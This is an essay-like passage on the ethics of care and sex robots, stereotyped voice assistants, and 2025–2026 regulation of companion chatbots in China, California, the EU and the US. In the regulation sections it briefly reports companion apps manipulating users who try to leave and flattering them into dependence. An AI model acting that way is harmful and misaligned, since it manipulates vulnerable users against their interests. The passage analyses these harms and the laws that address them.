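Prescott and Robillard (2020) observed in *Are friends electric?* that a social robot could appear to talk like an adult while understanding its situation less well than a two-year-old. Language models have since improved robots' conversation, but a robot nanny would also need to understand what is happening around it, for example by noticing when a toddler in the next room has gone quiet.

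Sparrow took a harsher view of deception in *The march of the robot dogs*. He argued that enjoying a robot pet requires a morally deplorable kind of sentimentality, which violates a weak duty to see the world accurately. He also argued that it is unethical to make robots that encourage such delusion. His argument is hard on someone with severe dementia, who may no longer be able to keep such a duty, and it doesn't apply to a woman who knows her robot seal is a machine and strokes it because it is soft.

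Defenders of care robots argue that the alternative is often a carer who stays for fifteen minutes, or nobody at all. Some carers neglect or hit old people, which a reliable machine would not do. People may also find it less embarrassing to have a machine help them use the toilet. Amanda Sharkey accepts part of this case. In *Robots and human dignity* (2014), she argued that robots can increase frail people's dignity by letting them do more for themselves.

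Field studies partly support the defenders. Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008) compared a living dog with Sony's robot dog Aibo among 38 residents of care homes. Residents with either one became less lonely than those with neither, and the robot helped about as much as the dog. The much larger Australian trial of Paro, the robotic seal, found only small benefits over usual care.

But these studies added a robot to residents' existing care, and they show that this can be better than adding nothing. They did not test what happens when a manager buys robots and dismisses half the staff, which is closer to what the Sharkeys fear.

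For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese care home try out several robots. Staff soon stopped using a lifting machine because wheeling it from room to room took time they could have spent with residents. The other robots needed supervision. If this is typical, robots of that generation were unlikely to replace many carers or to relieve the shortage of carers.

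Ethical reasoning would help a robot protect the dignity of the people it cares for. The robot might ask before lifting someone, close the bathroom door, or judge when to remind a confused man that it is a machine. Ethical reasoning would do little about the loss of human contact, because the family or the care home decides how much contact to provide. A robot could tell a son that his mother has had no visitors for nine days, but it couldn't visit her in his place. If it looked after her with great tact, he might feel even less need to come, and he would also lose the practice in caring that Vallor values.

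The ability to refuse would not help much either. If the robot refused to wash the mother until a human carer came, she would be dirty as well as lonely.

### Partners who never refuse

In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), David Levy predicted that people would fall in love with robots and have sex with them. He thought this would mostly be a good thing, especially for people who would otherwise have no partner. Borenstein and Arkin's *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy* mentions shyness, disability and bad experiences as reasons someone might prefer a machine.

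The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson launched a campaign against sex robots in 2015. She argues that their makers use prostitution as their model for a relationship. In her view, the buyer of sex attends only to his own wishes and treats the seller as a thing. Richardson expects sex robots to strengthen this attitude towards women and children rather than give buyers a harmless outlet.

A machine without desires can neither consent nor refuse, so having sex with it doesn't violate its consent, and any objection to it has to concern people. One of Sparrow's examples is a man who builds a robot that looks like his former partner and sexually assaults it. Many people would think he had done something wrong even if she never found out. The former partner hasn't consented, and a robot with better reasoning couldn't consent on her behalf.

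The worry about most sex robots, which will not be copies of a particular woman, is that a partner who never refuses teaches its owner to expect the same from people. After five years with a robot that always agrees to sex, a man may take a girlfriend's tiredness as an insult. Borenstein and Arkin add that a robot that cannot rebuff its user may disappoint him by spoiling the illusion that it is taking part willingly.

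Sullins thinks there should be ethical limits on how far designers manipulate people into loving a machine. Borenstein and Arkin quote his remark that bonds with robots could be as real as those with "our beloved pets and insincere lovers". The comparison suggests a risk, since an insincere lover can do a lot of damage.

Danaher is less opposed to sex robots in general. He argues that what a sex robot symbolises depends on its design and the culture around it, both of which people can change, and that predictions about its effects go beyond the evidence. But he has argued that there may be a case for criminal laws against robots for acting out rape or child abuse. He also thinks that a robot could become a friend in Aristotle's highest sense, with goodwill and shared values on both sides. Prescott and Robillard report that he considers the obstacles to such friendship technical. They doubt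 that Aristotle's ideal is the right standard, because people also value unequal relationships, such as those with pets.

Sparrow's *Robots, Rape, and Representation* (2017) explains why letting a sex robot refuse, as a remedy for robots that never do, could make things worse. Some users would ignore the refusal and use the robot to act out a rape. A refusal that the owner can override may therefore teach a worse lesson than no refusal at all. To avoid this, the robot would have to shut down, or at least become useless for sex, as soon as it said no.

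A robot partner would not need ethical reasoning to refuse its owner. It could refuse at random one evening in five, and he would still have to get used to hearing no. Ethical reasoning would let it refuse for better reasons, such as that he is drunk and violent, or that he has cancelled on his friends three times this month to stay in with it. Such refusals could reduce the harm considerably, because the absence of refusal is a large part of the problem with robot partners, though not with robot carers.

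It wouldn't remove the harm Richardson describes, because the owner would know that the robot had no wishes of its own and that he could exchange it for a more obliging model.

When Cox-George and Bewley looked for evidence on the health effects of sex robots for *I, Sex Robot* (2018), they found no original data. The closest research is on pornography, whose effects on behaviour are still disputed. Nyholm et al. discuss the concern that sex robots will keep people from human relationships, but practising with a robot might also give a shy man the confidence to ask someone out. To find out, researchers would have to follow buyers and their partners for years, and so far there have been few buyers.

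### Voices, faces and colours

In 2017 journalists insulted the leading voice assistants and asked them for sex. Lima and Morisseau recount that the assistants, most of which had female voices, tended to give coy or submissive answers. When a user called Siri a bitch, it replied, "I'd blush if I could", which UNESCO used as the title of a 2019 report. This could happen even if no engineer held a low opinion of women. If a company gives its product a woman's voice and wants it never to offend a customer, the product may end up sounding like a woman who doesn't mind abuse.

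People readily apply stereotypes to robots. Eyssel and Hegel (2012) showed participants a robot head with either short or long hair. Participants considered the short-haired robot, which looked male, better suited to typically male tasks, and the long-haired one better suited to typically female tasks. In *Robots and Racism* (2018), Bartneck and colleagues used a test in which participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot someone who might be armed. Participants showed the same racial bias against robots with dark surfaces as they did against Black people.

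These experiments show that prejudice about people extends to robots, but it is less clear whether robots then make the prejudice worse. Lima and Morisseau point out that companies don't release their customers' conversations, so outsiders don't know how often users insult an assistant or whether they are joking. Lima and Morisseau think that insulting an assistant in private does little to spread a social norm, but that doing it in front of others may make contempt for women seem normal.

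Designers can't avoid the problem by changing a robot's colour. In *Robotics Has a Race Problem* (2019), Sparrow argues that white robots leave their makers open to charges of racism, while black or brown ones risk presenting people of those races as slaves. The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour. Bryson's advice to treat robots as owned tools is harder to follow when a robot looks like someone whose ancestors were enslaved.

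A machine that could reason about ethics could at least stop flirting with people who abuse it, though companies have already changed many of these flirtatious replies without giving their machines that ability. Some assistants now also challenge the abuse. In 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released a feature that lets Alexa explain to abusive users why their remarks are sexist.

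Lima and Morisseau expect such lectures to backfire, because people who feel that a machine is controlling them may insult it more to assert their freedom. They also think that treating insults to Alexa like the harassment of women could trivialise what women experience. Their evidence is indirect and includes a study of 1,486 Chinese students, in which both men and women found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronising. A machine with good judgement might avoid some of this by ignoring a joke and objecting only when a child is listening.

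A robot that could reason about ethics would still have the voice, face and colour its manufacturer chose. Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in 2021. A robot maker could similarly make its customers choose a voice, but some would probably still want a robot maid to sound like a woman.

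## What laws and standards require

Governments have begun to regulate companion chatbots, but none of the main rules requires a machine to reason about ethics. Instead, companies must meet duties such as telling users that they are talking to a machine and referring suicidal people to a crisis line. A chatbot that only follows such rules is what Moor called an implicit ethical agent, so the rules mostly fit the view that safe design is enough. A few rules, however, demand results that no company could achieve with a timer or a list of banned words.

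### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking to offer the public continuing emotional support or company. Customer service, study aids and work assistants are exempt if they involve no such support or company, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The definition includes speech but does not mention robots. It would probably cover a robot that keeps an elderly man company, but not one that only cleans his floor.

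Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must also ask for details such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user is clearly about to harm himself, or is losing a lot of money, the provider must step in and promptly reach that contact. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent before offering a child under 14 any other human-like service.

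One rule addresses the manipulative responses to users' goodbyes that De Freitas found on companion apps. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep her there. If her goodbye is a sign that she means to kill herself, the provider must both end the conversation and intervene. It can do both by calling her emergency contact, but only if it has recognised the suicide risk.

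Applying the ban on flattery takes even more judgement. Providers may not cater to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. A company can easily count the hours a widow talks to her robot, but hours don't measure harm. Four hours on the anniversary of her husband's death may do her good, while twenty minutes a day may be harmful if the robot spends them agreeing that her daughter is selfish. To obey this rule, a company needs a program that can tell these cases apart, or staff who read the conversations.

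Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for loose definitions and for using a single criterion to decide which users are vulnerable. They want a user's mental state to count too. That could help a deluded adult, whom the special protections for minors and old people don't cover. But companies would then have to assess every user's mental health.

China's rules for old people are mild. Providers must guide them towards healthy use, warn them of risks and answer their requests for help. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes the December 2025 draft, which would also have banned services that imitate an old person's relatives. The final text omits this ban, so a company may still be able to sell a widow a robot that talks like her late husband.

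The fines are tiny for a large company. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, puts them at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations, and up to $30,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would cost it far more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent suspended their custom companion features before the rules took effect, according to NDTV's *Like My Lover*. Regulators had already punished three platforms in April, but under separate rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

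In September 2026, China's internet regulator proposed new rules for minors that would repeat the ban on virtual partners and relatives and could bring heavier fines. Digital Trends' *China aims a total ban on AI companions* reports that a platform with income above 1 million yuan (about $149,000) could have to pay up to ten times that income. The proposal was open to public comment until 17 October.

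### California's chatbot laws and toy ban

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A smart speaker is exempt only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to arouse its user's emotions. A home robot that remembers its owner's troubles and asks about them the next morning would therefore probably fall under the law.

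The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

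Injured users can enforce the law by suing for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These numbers will be useful because little is known about how often users need help, but they could be misleading. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine's case alone would add more than 100 referrals to such a report, but the count would not include the fact that he died.

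In September 2026 California added Adam's Law, named after Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Operators will have to notify parents in some cases when a child threatens self-harm. They must also assess risks every year and undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) reports that the law also limits young users' time on AI platforms and restricts targeted advertising.

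Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. It would have kept chatbots away from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots couldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Companies probably couldn't guarantee this for a language model, so the bill would likely have banned minors from using chatbots in practice.

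California has a four-year ban on making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. The ban fits the view that people should keep some roles away from machines, though its time limit leaves room for safer toys later. It also resembles the moratorium that van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed, except that it applies whether or not the maker claims that its toy can reason about ethics. It will not stop children from talking to a chatbot on a parent's phone.

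### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that put AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

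The European ban's requirement of significant harm narrows its scope. If a companion app makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye and she stays another ten minutes, the app has manipulated her, but a regulator would struggle to show that this did significant harm. China's rule on leaving requires no proof of harm, so it is much easier to apply here. The European ban is better suited to a robot that persuades a confused man to hand over his savings, and its fines are large enough to worry the robot's maker.

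The Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. As adopted, the Act set this duty to start on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Disclosure protects people from fraud, but it probably does little about one-way bonds or flattery, which can affect even people who know they are talking to a machine.

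### Federal action in the United States

American states have acted faster than Congress. New York and then California passed laws on companion chatbots with similar transparency and safety rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The Forum also describes investigations by Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

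In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children. Such orders collect information and do not require companies to change their products. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced the following month, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check every user's age. Like California's toy ban, it would keep children away from the machines instead of trying to improve how the machines behave.

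### Technical standards

Standards for robots are mostly voluntary and carry no fines of their own, although a hospital can refuse to buy a robot that doesn't meet them. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots that do chores, help people move, or carry people. The manufacturer lists the hazards, such as a robot tipping over or pressing too hard on someone's arm, and reduces each one by changing the design, adding a guard or warning the user. This is purely safe design, and it would do little to help Fossa's patient, whose robot feeds her against her will.

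BS 8611, a British guide from 2016, applies risk assessment to what it calls ethical hazards, which include deception, loss of privacy and too much dependence on a robot. A designer who follows it would assess a child's attachment to a talking bear as a risk before the bear goes on sale, so the bear doesn't need to reason about ethics itself.

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for turning values into engineering requirements. A team asks people who will be affected by a product what matters to them, ranks the answers and writes requirements that engineers can test. If care home residents say they value dignity, for example, the team might require the robot to close the bathroom door before it helps anyone undress. The process can produce a robot that treats people more respectfully than one built to ISO 13482 alone, but this depends on the team asking the right people. A company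 could also use the process to decide that its robot needs some ability to weigh values itself, so the standard is neutral on whether robots should reason about ethics.

China has also issued standards for humanoid robots. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe them as a response to questions of physical safety and responsibility that arise when AI operates in the physical world. They see the standards as part of a system that also includes the rules on human-like services and a new procedure for reviewing the ethics of AI projects. A company that sells a talking humanoid may therefore have to consider the risk that users become dependent on it as well as the risk of physical injuries, such as a crushed hand.

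### Harms nobody listed

Fixed duties can miss harms that lawmakers didn't foresee. SB 243 has no rule against flattery, so a chatbot could meet all of the law's duties while taking its user's side in every quarrel with her sister. A reminder every three hours to take a break would not have addressed the slow change that Mathias Habib's parents describe in his conversations.

Lawmakers' best response is to require someone to keep looking for new harms. Adam's Law requires yearly risk assessments and outside audits. China requires a safety assessment when a provider launches a human-like service, adds features to it or reaches a million registered users. These rules leave the judgement with people, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins would want. But an auditor who tests a chatbot for an afternoon may miss a problem that takes three months to develop, and auditors will not be present when a user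 needs a sensible answer.

### What age checks cost

A company can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children, and to find out, it may have to check adults' ages too. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot about her marriage may not want to give the same company a copy of her passport. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243 along with industry groups, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

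SB 243 avoids some of this problem by protecting only users whom the operator knows to be minors, but this also gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages. China requires providers to identify minors while protecting users' privacy, and forbids them to share conversations with third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise. These limits reduce the damage that age checks can do, but a provider that collects passports can still leak them.

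A simpler answer is to give some protections to everyone. An adult loses very little if her chatbot reminds her to take a break or lets her leave when she says goodbye. Companies would then need age checks only for products that adults may use and children may not, such as virtual partners. These checks would still be intrusive for adults who want a virtual partner, but everyone else would avoid them.

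### When a rule takes a companion away

Li Linlin, a 24-year-old in China, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years when the service closed. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that she cried for days and never got to say goodbye. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, said AI had helped her when she moved to a new city for her first job and had no friends her own age there. Some users tried to revive their companions by uploading old conversations to other apps.

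Defenders of the rules can point to a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also quotes experts who fear that constant conversation without conflict will leave people less able to cope with real relationships. Li's grief could be a sign of the dependence that worried the regulators, but it doesn't show that the relationship was bad for her, since people also grieve for good friends.

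The survey supports protecting children much more strongly than it supports separating Li from her companion. China bans virtual partners only for minors, and its rules encourage providers to develop companionship for old people. The companies removed more than the rules specifically required, perhaps because nobody could be sure how much affection would count as inducing dependence. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by giving examples of what providers may still offer adults.

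Laws could also require companies to close companion services gradually. China's rules require providers to announce a closure in advance where possible, but set no minimum notice period. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao let users view and export their companions' data until mid-October, according to NDTV, but an export only preserves old messages and doesn't let users keep talking to the companion. A few months of continued service would have given people like Li time to say goodbye and find company elsewhere.
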